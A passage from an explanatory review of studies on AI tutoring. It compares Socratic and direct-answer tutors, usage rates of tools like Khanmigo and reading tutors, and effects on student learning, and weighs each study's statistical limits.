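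On a same-day test of harder versions of the practiced problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the two groups with explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The evidence is not strong because the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the Socratic group had no advantage on a question about an unpracticed skill or on one that combined several skills.

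Socratic tutoring also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for the explanations. In the same time, the other groups could have practiced on nearly twice as many problems and might have caught up. But participants found Socratic tutoring less frustrating and more interesting, which is encouraging for adoption.

Neither kind of explanation in this experiment reliably worked better than showing the correct equation, although participants rated the explanations as more helpful. The results were more favorable to direct help in an older experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), in which some of the 274 participants saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT. These participants gained 17 percent, while those with no help gained less than 2 percent. Seeing a solution does not prevent learning, so the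 harm in Turkey probably came more from students using answers as a substitute for trying.

### Making students wait

A developer could also let the tutor answer freely but make the student work alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this approach in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* and expected it to help. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students spent 25 minutes studying an economics textbook for a test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. One group had only the book, another had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after reading alone for ten minutes.

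Waiting does not appear to have helped students and may well have lowered their scores. Students with continuous access to the tutor scored 0.34 SD above the textbook group. Those who waited scored 0.13 SD above it, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 SD difference between the two tutor groups fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

Students' messages suggest a reason. Students with continuous access started with the text and gradually used the tutor more. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, which Fischer and colleagues think broke up their studying. These students also had ten fewer minutes of help. The tutor most benefited students who started out knowing less and who said they were not prone to procrastination or distraction.

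These findings count against a rule that students should always work alone before using AI. They are weaker evidence about guardrails on homework, because the students in Berlin had not seen the test questions and so had no answers to copy. Asking the tutor about a passage was a way of studying it.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed AI help on a task where students could rely on the AI's work. In a University of Michigan data science course in 2023, 97 graduate students examined faulty code and wrote a hint for the person who wrote it. Some worked alone, and some could press a button to see a hint from GPT-4. The rest wrote their own hint, then saw GPT-4's and revised theirs.

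Students who got the AI's hint late wrote the best hints on average. Of their hints, 12.5 percent missed every mistake in the code, compared with 25 percent for students who had the button from the start and about 45 percent for those without AI. The advantage did not carry over to the test at the end of the four-week course. Students who had worked without AI averaged 5.70 out of 10, those who had the button 4.75 and those who had delayed help 5.67.

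The pattern resembles the Turkish one, in that students with immediate help scored lowest and those with delayed help scored about the same as those with no AI, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The comparison included only 55 students, partly because a misprint in the syllabus led some to think the test was optional. Delayed help also took a median of 28 minutes in the first week, compared with about 11 for the other groups. The extra effort improved the hints but produced no measurable gain in skill.

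### OpenAI's evidence on Study Mode

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the experiment behind the company's claim of promising gains from tools like Study Mode. More than 300 college students prepared for neuroscience and microeconomics exams. A control group studied with Google Search, YouTube and other ordinary online resources, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups had slightly different versions of Study Mode for sessions of about 40 minutes.

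In microeconomics, students with Study Mode scored roughly 15 percent higher than the control group. In neuroscience they scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI says technical and onboarding problems cut into study time in the neuroscience group. The reported effects are intent-to-treat, so they include students who barely used the tool.

A clear gain on one of two exams is encouraging. But the experiment had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it cannot show that Study Mode teaches better than the chatbot's default behavior. ChatGPT users would need that comparison to decide whether to turn the mode on. In March 2026, OpenAI described its analysis as still under way.

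OpenAI's later publications have not settled whether withholding answers improves unaided performance. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment at Bocconi University in which access to GPT-4o raised students' grades on a business case by almost one point on a five-point scale. The students had ChatGPT while they wrote, and the Turkish results show how far such a gain can diverge from unaided performance. In November 2026 the company released a report on education that included no learning results, according to a Korean-language summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). In the report, OpenAI cautions that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends that governments require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

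A better answer may come from Estonia, where the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI on a study meant to follow nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 for several months. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study of the national program behind the study, reported that learning outcomes were not yet known and findings were due later in 2026.

### Why the timing of the test matters

Bastani, Fischer and Asher and their colleagues each tested students in the same session they studied in. Tests given this soon can rank kinds of help differently from later tests. Suppose one student reads a full solution to the garden problem while another struggles through it with hints. Five minutes later, the first student can repeat the steps from fresh memory and may do just as well as the second. After two weeks, the first student may have forgotten the steps, while the second has had some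 practice at producing them unprompted.

Psychologists have seen such reversals with simpler material. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students either reread a passage or practice recalling it. The students who reread did better on a test after five minutes, but those who practiced recall did better after a week. An immediate test may therefore understate any benefit to skill from withholding answers. The Berlin students read, asked questions and took the test immediately afterward, so the advantage of continuous access might shrink or reverse on a later test.

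Delay can also shrink a difference between groups. An advantage from 13 minutes of tutoring may fade, and students who did badly in a practice session can catch up by revising before the exam. Students lose little by copying one worksheet but may lose a great deal by copying every worksheet for a year, which a single session cannot measure.

Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (March 2026) reported that no long-term studies had shown generative AI's effects on learning. Li and colleagues have since reported results over whole academic terms, but for mixtures of tools. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a study that would fit the question much better. Students would have no tutor, a tutor that withholds answers, or a version of it that explains, and would take a test without AI two weeks after the unit. The researchers had not run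 the study as of August.

### Why newer models may give different results

The Turkish, Berlin and Michigan studies all used GPT-4, but open chatbots no longer get school math wrong half the time. Bastani and colleagues estimate that on problems GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100, roughly as much as GPT Tutor did. A current chatbot would probably produce near-perfect practice work, so teachers and students would have even less warning that the students were learning little.

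Whether it would do as much harm is harder to say. The estimated exam loss on those same problems was 3.5 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More accurate answers with clearer explanations could help the students who read them. But students who noticed an error in 2023 had to think about it, and better answers could leave students with less reason to check anything.

Guardrailed tutors have probably improved as well. The result from Asher and colleagues, who used a 2026 model, is consistent with this, but their tutor also stepped in automatically after every error, so the model may not be the cause. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. Both are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that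 students learn more from a better model.

### When withholding seems to help

Withholding answers helps most clearly where students would otherwise copy them. In the Turkish classes, the problems had definite answers, students could get one with a four-word message, and having it improved their grades. The case for withholding them is much weaker when a student wants to know what a textbook term means. That student needs an explanation, and a tutor that replies with a question may only slow them down.

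Students should probably attempt a problem first and get help soon after a mistake. Among people who had Socratic tutoring in the fence experiment, those who corrected more of their errors with the tutor's help scored higher on the test and felt less frustrated. This is only a correlation, and abler people may have found the hints easier to use. But it fits the idea that people benefit from eventually solving the problem, and that withholding an answer does nothing by itself.

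For the same reason, a tutor should eventually stop withholding the answer. Asher and colleagues' tutor gave the equation after six replies, and Eedi's teachers stopped the questioning when students had had enough. A student who has made no progress after several hints is unlikely to gain much from another.

The tutors with the better results also had information about each problem in advance. GPT Tutor had teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, LearnLM had a description of the misconception behind each wrong choice, and the fence tutor had the correct equation with an explanation. Someone who pastes homework into Study Mode usually provides none of this. Current models can solve most school problems without an answer key, but they still lack information about what the student's teacher wants practiced and which method the class has learned.

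Students in these experiments also had few ways to avoid the tutor. In Turkey, a teacher and another staff member made sure nobody opened other websites, and the Berlin laboratory blocked other sites. Asher and colleagues excluded ten people who failed a check for AI-assisted cheating. The measured effects therefore describe people who had little choice but to accept the hints, unlike a student using Study Mode at home.

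## How much students use tutors they are given

Teachers in ordinary schools can give students an AI tutor, but the students usually decide whether to ask it for help. Until 2026 there was hardly any rigorous evidence on how often American schoolchildren ask. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers collected by October 2025. It found 20 with strong causal evidence, but no high-quality causal study of students in American K-12 schools. Several trials published since then have followed students for months.

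### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, removed most of the usual obstacles to using a tutor. In Hamilton County, middle school students below grade level in math already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each of the 18 schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice, worksheets and other math software. Students could open Khanmigo with one click from the exercise page. It gave hints and asked questions but did not give the answer, and students who couldn't think what to type could click a suggested prompt.

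In the second year, students still in the remedial program averaged more than 45 minutes of practice a week on Khan Academy, most of it without the tutor. The table gives figures from *One Click Away* for 563 students in that year, whose messages the researchers matched to the exercises they were working on. An exercise session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

| Measure | Result | Share of what |
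|---|---|---|
| Students who messaged Khanmigo at least once | 96% | All 563 students |
| Practice days with a message | 33% | The median student's practice days |
| Exercise sessions with a message | 14% | The median student's exercise sessions |
| Sessions with a mistake and a message | 17% | The median student's sessions with a mistake |
| Messages with a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | All messages sent during exercises |

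The figures of 96, 33, 17 and 14.5 percent have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied as if each were a share of the one before. The product, about 0.8 percent, is not a share of students, days or messages.

The students sent 94,485 messages during exercises, of which about 13,700 contained a question or some reasoning. That averages around 24 per student over the school year, or one for every two days of practice. A few heavy users pull the average up, so the typical student probably sent fewer.

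The other messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions (39.4 percent), clicks on suggested prompts (24.2 percent), low-effort messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer (12.6 percent), and messages unrelated to math (9.3 percent), such as one student's request for an essay on the history of pizza.

The bare answers are hard to interpret. In one exchange that the researchers paraphrase, Khanmigo asks how the student got 48, and the student types "6 x 8". The reply is minimal, but it is what the tutor asked for. A student who cooperates fully with Socratic tutoring will send many messages like it, so the 14.5 percent probably understates how often students were thinking. It better measures how often they wrote out a question or an explanation.

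In sessions where students made a mistake and sent the tutor at least one message, they sent a median of three messages and an average of 6.5. Use fell short mainly because students didn't start conversations often enough.

### What produced the gains

Assignment to the program raised math scores by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. Almost all of the gain came in the second year, when students practiced more. The estimated effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.084 SD in the second, but the difference between the two years could be due to chance. The overall gain is borderline statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.039 by the researchers' main method and 0.051 by a more cautious one.

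Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain more to practice than to the tutor, partly because practice alone could explain all of it. Scores rose by about 0.007 SD per hour on the platform. In an earlier analysis of Khan Academy use without an AI tutor, the gain was about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 in the classrooms that were best at turning practice into mastered skills.

They also compared students within the program. Those who mastered more skills each week improved more, but the number of chats made no difference after controlling for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if Khanmigo helped a student master a skill, the comparison would attribute the resulting improvement to the skill and none of it to Khanmigo. Struggling students may also chat more, which would make chatting look less useful than it is.

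The most persuasive reason to doubt that Khanmigo produced most of the gain is how little students used it. The median student left it unused in 86 percent of exercise sessions. It may still have helped the few times students used it, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of the practice, because every student in the program got both. A third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have settled the question.

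Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers the larger implied effect of 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he describes it as the result of isolating the students who stayed in the remedial program for all of the second year. Oreopoulos and Low deliberately avoided that comparison because students leave the program by improving, so those who remain are disproportionately the ones it did not help. Instead, they scaled up the 0.084 SD to allow for the roughly 40 percent of the time that assigned students spent outside the program. This assumes that students who left stopped benefiting. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

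Khan's point about the comparison group is better supported. In 14 of the 18 schools, students in that group used other math software for at least part of their sessions. The trial therefore measured the gain over what the district already had, which is a harder test than a comparison with no software.

### How 96 percent and 15 percent can both be right

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, a 2026 post about changes to Khanmigo, reports that only around 15 percent of students with access engage with the tutor, a far lower figure than the Tennessee trial's. The gap is partly due to the settings. The Tennessee students had activated their accounts and had a regular time to practice, with an adult in the room. Khan Academy's figure covers everyone with access, which presumably includes many students whose teachers rarely assign anything on the site.

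The definitions differ too. A Tennessee student who sends a single message in a school year counts toward the 96 percent. Khan Academy doesn't define "engage" or say what period it covers. In a typical week of the Tennessee trial, about half of the students who practiced opened no chat. Usage among the same students could therefore be reported as 96 percent, around 50 percent or 33 percent, depending on whether the measure covers a year, a week or a day.

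Khan Academy also reports an average of 269,000 interactions with Khanmigo each weekday and more than 108 million since 2023. The totals could be this large even if 85 percent of students did not use it.

In April 2026 Khan told the news site Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo "was a non-event" and that they "just didn't use it much". He compared Khanmigo to someone who walks into a class, sits at the back and waits for students to ask for help, and said, "Some will; most won't." The Miami Herald also ran the interview, under the title *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

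Some people took this as an admission that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan denied saying or believing this. He claimed that the first version "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped". When students did engage, he writes, Khanmigo probed their reasoning and behaved like a human tutor.

The reply is consistent with the original remark, and low use doesn't prove that a tutor is bad. But Khan gives no figure for how much the engaged students learned, and they might have done well without the tutor. Khan Academy reports "promising early findings" on whether students can solve the next problem alone, but again gives no numbers. It has since redesigned Khanmigo to take part in practice without waiting for a question.

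### Minutes planned and minutes used

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough*, a Stanford study by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), reports two randomized trials with about 350 elementary students, most of them from poor families. Students were supposed to use the tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks, in an after-school program in one district and during the school day in the other. The tutor's maker, which the researchers don't name, says that students usually start to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

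The researchers wanted to know whether students would use the tutor more if they had a human helper. Some students worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were program staff in the after-school district and middle school students in the other district.

| Average minutes per week | After school | During school |
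|---|---|---|
| Planned for students working alone | 60 | 60 |
| Company's threshold for benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Used by students working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Used by students with a helper | about 3.2 | about 9.6 |

Children working alone thus used about 4 percent of the planned time in one district and 9 percent in the other. These averages include the many children who never logged on: only 60.7 percent of those working alone after school ever used the tutor, and 53.3 percent of those in the other district. Even in weeks when children did use it, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 during school, both under the threshold. (Chalkbeat reported these as minutes per session, but Robinson and colleagues give them as weekly figures.)

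Children with a helper read 71 percent more stories after school and 80 percent more during school, but they still read very little. In the after-school district, the increase was from 0.28 stories a week to 0.48. This happened even though the helpers' sessions set aside only about 15 minutes for the tutor, with the rest for check-ins and reflection. Over the whole trial, the helpers added about 22 minutes of use per child in one district and 98 in the other. They did not increase the number of children who logged on at all. Reading scores did not improve either, which is unsurprising given how little extra reading the children did.

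Robinson told Chalkbeat that the researchers don't know why use was so low, and that teachers may have directed students to other, possibly worthwhile, activities. Some of the low use may therefore reflect sessions that never took place rather than children turning the tutor down. The Tennessee records are more informative about refusal because they count the days and exercises when a student was already on the platform and the tutor was available.

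The children who used the reading tutor tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education. If that pattern is common, schools that buy a tutor to help struggling students may mainly help students who are not struggling.

Use was also low outside these two districts. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI reading tutor that several states have paid for. Of 8,036 young students at risk of falling behind in reading, 249 (about 3 percent) used Amira for the recommended time. Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, answers such criticism by pointing to repeated independent findings that it helps, which could be true even if few students use it as recommended.

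In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle school students had access to Goblins, a math practice site whose AI tutor can chat, talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of these students solved at least two problems a week over the school year. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied the program, suspects students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Teachers chose which problems to assign, so some of the use reflects their instructions.

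Two problems a week is not much, though, and only 6 percent of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week. Those who solved two or more problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who solved fewer, but that may be because they were more motivated.

### Lower grades at Maryland

Liu also led a trial at the University of Maryland, with a more worrying result. The university had built an AI assistant and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In the fall of 2025, the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course sites. The study included 2,379 undergraduates in courses ranging from English to biology. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials each instructor selected.

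*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course with and without the AI tutor. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections that had it. Recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes on the course site, was 0.90 SD lower. Students in these sections also viewed fewer pages and were active on fewer days. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

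Some of the drop in page views is harmless, because a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to look it up. The fall in discussion posts and assignments is harder to explain that way. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users to report asking their instructor fewer questions.

Liu and colleagues also analyzed what students asked the assistant for:

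- 73.8 percent asked for information, explanations or solutions.
- 11.3 percent were for practice or test preparation.
- 0.7 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work.

The last figure is striking because feedback is the only kind of help listed that requires a student to have produced something first. But the first category is so broad that it groups a student who wants to understand natural selection with one who wants the answer to question 4. Liu and colleagues caution that the categories are not direct evidence of cognitive offloading.

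The instructors could also set the assistant to either a tutoring mode or direct instruction. Where they chose direct instruction, students who asked for explanations were using the assistant as the instructors intended. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving instructors a configurable assistant. It can't show that students rejected guidance, or that a tutor set to withhold answers would lower grades.

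The small number of instructors is a more basic problem. Although the trial had 2,379 students, the lottery assigned only 30 instructors, and students in the same class share a teacher, a grading style and a set of assignments. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that an instructor's choices about AI are tied to the instructor, the course and the institution. A lottery among several hundred instructors would balance out such differences. With 15 in each group, a couple of strict graders or unusually demanding courses in one group could noticeably change the result. The researchers reduced this risk by randomizing among instructors of the same or similar courses, but could not remove it.

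A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates the loss across all courses at 0.29 SD, with p below 0.10. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in fewer than one in ten such trials. Researchers usually want fewer than one in twenty. The evidence is clearer for sections of the same course, though that comparison includes fewer instructors.

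The instructors were also volunteers. The University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* invited interested instructors to fill out a form. This does not bias the comparison between the two groups, but instructors who did not want to use an AI assistant might get different results with one.

Finally, course grades don't measure unaided performance. If a course gives credit for quizzes and discussion posts, a student who skips them gets a lower grade even after learning just as much. Some of the loss in grades could therefore be the fall in participation counted a second time.

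The 19-university trial of tools that instructors designed themselves found no similar drop in engagement. Exam scores rose, and Li and colleagues estimated the change in engagement at −0.07 SD (95 percent confidence interval −0.35 to 0.20). Their engagement measures varied by course and included attendance, finished homework and activity on the course site, so they don't match Maryland's exactly, but a drop close to 0.90 SD would have been hard to miss.

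Li and colleagues attribute their better result to letting instructors design the AI. That may be right, though Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they picked the materials and the mode. A more specific difference is that many tools in the 19-university trial gave students something to do, such as practice questions or a role-play. When Li and colleagues asked students what they valued most, 49.2 percent of the 1,414 who answered mentioned practice and exam preparation. Only 2 percent mentioned support for critical thinking, a category that included a student who liked getting hints before answers.

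Even in this successful trial, about half of the 25 instructors who used the tools described student use as uneven or dependent on the context. One said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once", and another saw use increase as deadlines approached.

### Why students leave the tutor alone

In Tennessee, students neither typed a message nor clicked a suggested prompt in about five of every six sessions with a mistake. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to put their questions into words, which is plausible because the students most confused about an equation are also the least able to say what confuses them. That difficulty may explain why many messages said little, but it doesn't explain why students didn't click a prompt, which required no writing, unless they also didn't realize they needed help.

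Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on the finding that struggling students are the least likely to seek help unprompted. Some students who seem to avoid help may be getting it elsewhere. In Tennessee, a teacher or specialist was usually a few feet away, and the message records don't include questions students asked in person. The Overdeck Family Foundation, writing about the Stanford reading trials, lists a preference for asking the teacher among the possible reasons for low use. Students can also correct many mistakes themselves, such as a dropped minus sign, so not every session without a message was a missed opportunity.

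The Tennessee records are fairly consistent with habit as an explanation for how often students used Khanmigo. Students sent an average of 1.1 messages in sessions with a mistake and 0.8 in sessions without one, a smaller gap than expected if they had turned to the tutor mainly when stuck. The differences between students were much larger. The most frequent tenth sent a message on at least 71 percent of their practice days, and the least frequent tenth on 9 percent or fewer. Some students had apparently made the tutor part of their routine, but most had not. Between fall and spring, students in the remedial program increased their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, but their chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

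The same pattern could come from differences in motivation. Khan told Chalkbeat that the trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters", and Oreopoulos said that the technology is ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way. Talking with a tutor takes effort now, and the reward is a slightly better grasp of math later. According to the researchers' paraphrase, one student demanded the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

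Lack of motivation is too broad an explanation, because it can account for almost any failure. The students who ignored Khanmigo still worked through dozens of exercises over the year, so they were willing to do some math when an adult set aside the time and expected them to. They mostly did not make the additional, optional effort of using the tutor.

Khan puts part of the blame on the product, since students had to seek out the first Khanmigo themselves. Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default in January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A more serious fault is repeatedly giving the wrong kind of help, which gives a child good reason to stop asking. A mother in New Mexico, herself a teacher, told Jacobson that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira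 had her repeat it and spend time on what it meant, although the girl knew the meaning and needed help sounding it out.

None of these trials compared two products in the same classrooms, so they can't show whether low use came from a dull tutor or from students' unwillingness to use one. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tried a different tutor in the same Tennessee district, one that steps in without being asked. Among the explanations for low use of Khanmigo, habit and weak motivation have the most support, and difficulty wording questions has the least.

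The coaching itself may have put students off. When students asked Khanmigo for an answer, they got another question, so every message led to more work. They might have opened the chat far more often if it had solved the problem for them. No group in Tennessee had a version that did, so it is impossible to tell how many students were avoiding the guidance and how many would have ignored any chatbot.

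## What people choose when a direct answer is available

Unlike the Tennessee students, students in an Australasian programming course could either accept an AI assistant's guidance or ask for the solution. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Denny and colleagues (2026) tracked 885 of these students through one weekly lab in 2024. Half of them asked for a solution at least once.

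### An optional "See Solution" button

The lab had three short C programming tasks: writing a function that tests whether a number is prime, repairing one that looks for repeated values in a list, and repairing one that sums the values around a position in a grid. A GPT-4o chatbot could see students' code and would explain errors and concepts, but it was instructed not to write code. After starting a chat, students could press a "See Solution" button to get working code with an explanation. Their instructors told them they could use the button without penalty.

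Half of the students never pressed the button. Another 18 percent used it on one task, 18 percent on two and 14 percent on all three. Students were also fairly selective about when they used it. Nearly 40 percent asked for a solution on each of the prime-number and grid tasks, but only 17 percent did on the repeated-values task, which was probably the easiest because its only fault was a wrong starting value in a loop.

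Kapoor and colleagues compared this behavior with scores on the course's supervised pen-and-paper exams. In the lowest-scoring quarter of the class, 52 percent of students used the button at least once, compared with 42 percent in the highest-scoring quarter. Students in the lowest quarter were also about twice as likely to use it every time (19 percent compared with 9 percent). Weaker students may have needed more help, so the comparison can't show that seeing solutions lowered their scores.

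Students often said they had run out of time, but there is little evidence for this explanation in the logs. Of those who started on the first full day, 35 percent used a solution, compared with about half of those who started on any later day, and the differences between days were not statistically significant. Students who began on the day of the deadline were no more likely to press the button than those who began six days earlier. However, starting dates are only a rough measure of time pressure, since someone who starts early may have other assignments due.

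Students most often used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check an answer. Some worked backward from the solution to understand it. Others were curious, and 37 of the 440 users had at least one task where they first pressed the button after their own code had passed every test. A few blamed themselves, including one who admitted to getting lazy and another who wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy".

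Students who didn't press the button mostly said they would learn more, or feel more satisfied, if they solved the problem themselves. Some had already got all the help they needed from the chatbot. Others thought looking at the solution was cheating, although the instructors had explicitly allowed it.

The 50 percent figure is unlikely to apply to other courses. The three tasks together were worth 0.1 percent of the course grade, so students had little reason to work hard on them. The chatbot didn't receive the problem descriptions, which made its guidance worse. Students also had a week to work at home, so those who never pressed the button could have asked ChatGPT instead.

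In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 programming students rated assistants that either asked questions (Socratic) or answered directly, with full context or none. The Socratic assistant with full context got the lowest rating for helping students complete the task, 3.53 out of 5, while the other three got between 4.12 and 4.27. Students who used it also tended to find the interaction more stressful. They may have found its questions more annoying because the assistant clearly had the details of their work.

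### Chess players and the best-move button

Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how the solutions affected students' learning, because students chose whether to look at them. Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani from the Turkish trial, randomized access to answers in a chess experiment (*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, 2025).

Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the researchers recruited 216 chess-club members. Roughly half were over 18, and all had been training for at least a year. The players practiced at home for 12 weeks and earned $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

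*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an app in which two groups played against a chess engine adjusted to each player's level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted the player that there was a best move but did not reveal it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it and explained why it mattered. One group got only this automatic help. The other group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

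After the 12 weeks, players with the button had improved by 30 percent in tests without AI, and players without it had improved by 64 percent. According to Knowledge at Wharton, there was still a difference in follow-up tests some weeks later. This result is therefore stronger than most of the tutoring results, which come from a test taken minutes after practice.

Players who had a button for requesting AI help used it more over time. *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that they asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by the twelfth, when they were requesting help every three or four moves.

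They did better in training games at first, but the other group gradually caught up. The learning loss came from players asking for help with positions that were difficult but within their ability. Asking for help with trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference.

Players with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said in surveys that using it made training less rewarding. Playing fewer games probably explains only part of the loss. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would reduce a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, still well above 30 percent.

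Skill did not keep players from relying on the button too much. Motivation helped, but the researchers describe it in two ways. Poulidis writes that players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost substantially less. According to Knowledge at Wharton, players who enjoyed chess for its own sake regulated themselves somewhat better. Someone who plays many hours outside the app could lose less just because they get plenty of practice without the button, even if they have no more self-restraint than others. In both accounts, even the most motivated players did worse with the button than without it.

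Adding the button made the training less effective, but Glessmer notes that both groups still improved more than club members who had not joined the study. However, people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training may be more motivated to begin with.

### Giving up on hints

People can also gradually stop following guidance when they have no answer button to press. At the MIT Media Lab, Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes, in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, had 50 people learn about nuclear safety protocols, a subject they were expected to know nothing about. Participants watched a video, took a test, practiced with one of three AI systems and then immediately took another test. The first system was an unrestricted chatbot, and the second was a Socratic chatbot that gave hints but no final answers. The third used brain signals from a headband to adjust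 the difficulty of its questions, and was not a chatbot.

Users of the unrestricted chatbot improved more than users of either alternative, by at least 0.8 SD, a large difference. Most of them asked for the answers. Users of the Socratic chatbot at first tried to reason through its hints but gradually disengaged. Users of the adaptive system were the most engaged, as measured by the headband, but still learned less than users of the unrestricted chatbot.

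Clin Deffarges and colleagues attribute the unrestricted chatbot's success to the immediate test rather than to deeper learning. They may be right, but they had no delayed test to check this, and a simpler explanation is that the questions were mainly factual. Nobody can work out a reporting rule they have never heard of from a hint, the way a student can work out the sides of a garden. If hints were a poor way to learn this material, the participants who stopped engaging with them acted sensibly.

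With only about 17 people per system, the results are weak evidence of how common this disengagement is. But they show that someone can stay in a study mode after they stop trying, and a count of active users would miss this.

### What people like and what they think helps

In a study of university instructors, many participants preferred one of two assistants but thought they had learned more from the other. Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, asked 41 instructors, teaching assistants and other staff to bring a problem from their own teaching, such as students who won't take part in discussions. Each participant discussed the problem for ten minutes with a Socratic assistant and ten with a "narrative" one, which gave long lists of suggestions and examples. In a typical conversation, the Socratic assistant wrote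 431 words and the participant sent ten messages, while the narrative assistant wrote 1,765 words and the participant sent four.

| | Narrative assistant | Socratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors who preferred it | 21 | 13 |
| Instructors who credited it with what they had learned | 13 | 18 |

Only 39 percent gave matching answers to the two questions. One participant complained about the Socratic assistant, "I just want it to give me the solution", and another found a list of ten ideas overwhelming.

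Despite the mismatch, the instructors may have chosen well. They rated the narrative assistant higher for guidance they could act on, especially if they were experienced teachers. An experienced teacher with a class the next day may want ideas more than reflection. The learning was also self-reported, and nobody watched the next class to see whether anything had changed. The Socratic assistant ran on an older Llama model and the narrative one on ChatGPT, so some of the preference may have been for the better model.

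Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, did follow people afterwards. In a graduate robotics course at the Swiss university EPFL, they randomly assigned students to one of two GPT-5 tutors for three programming labs over six weeks. Both tutors could draw on the course materials. One was Socratic. The other assessed each student message, and if it was vague or merely asked for a solution, suggested two better versions and withheld help until the student improved it.

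The 66 students in the analysis found the Socratic tutor less efficient, and in the first lab those using it did perform 0.8 SD worse on the tasks than the other group. By the second lab the gap had disappeared. In the third, the Socratic group improved 0.72 SD more than the other group from the pre-test to the post-test. But it had started 0.52 SD behind, so it finished only about 0.2 SD ahead, and some of the catching up may have been chance.

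In a three-week team project afterwards, 52 students chose to use an unrestricted version of the chatbot, which left them freer to ask for answers. Those who had previously used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask for explanations and concepts, which was associated with better understanding in the oral exam. If the effect holds up, a few weeks of mildly annoying guidance could change what people choose later, and their first-week impressions would be a poor guide to its value.

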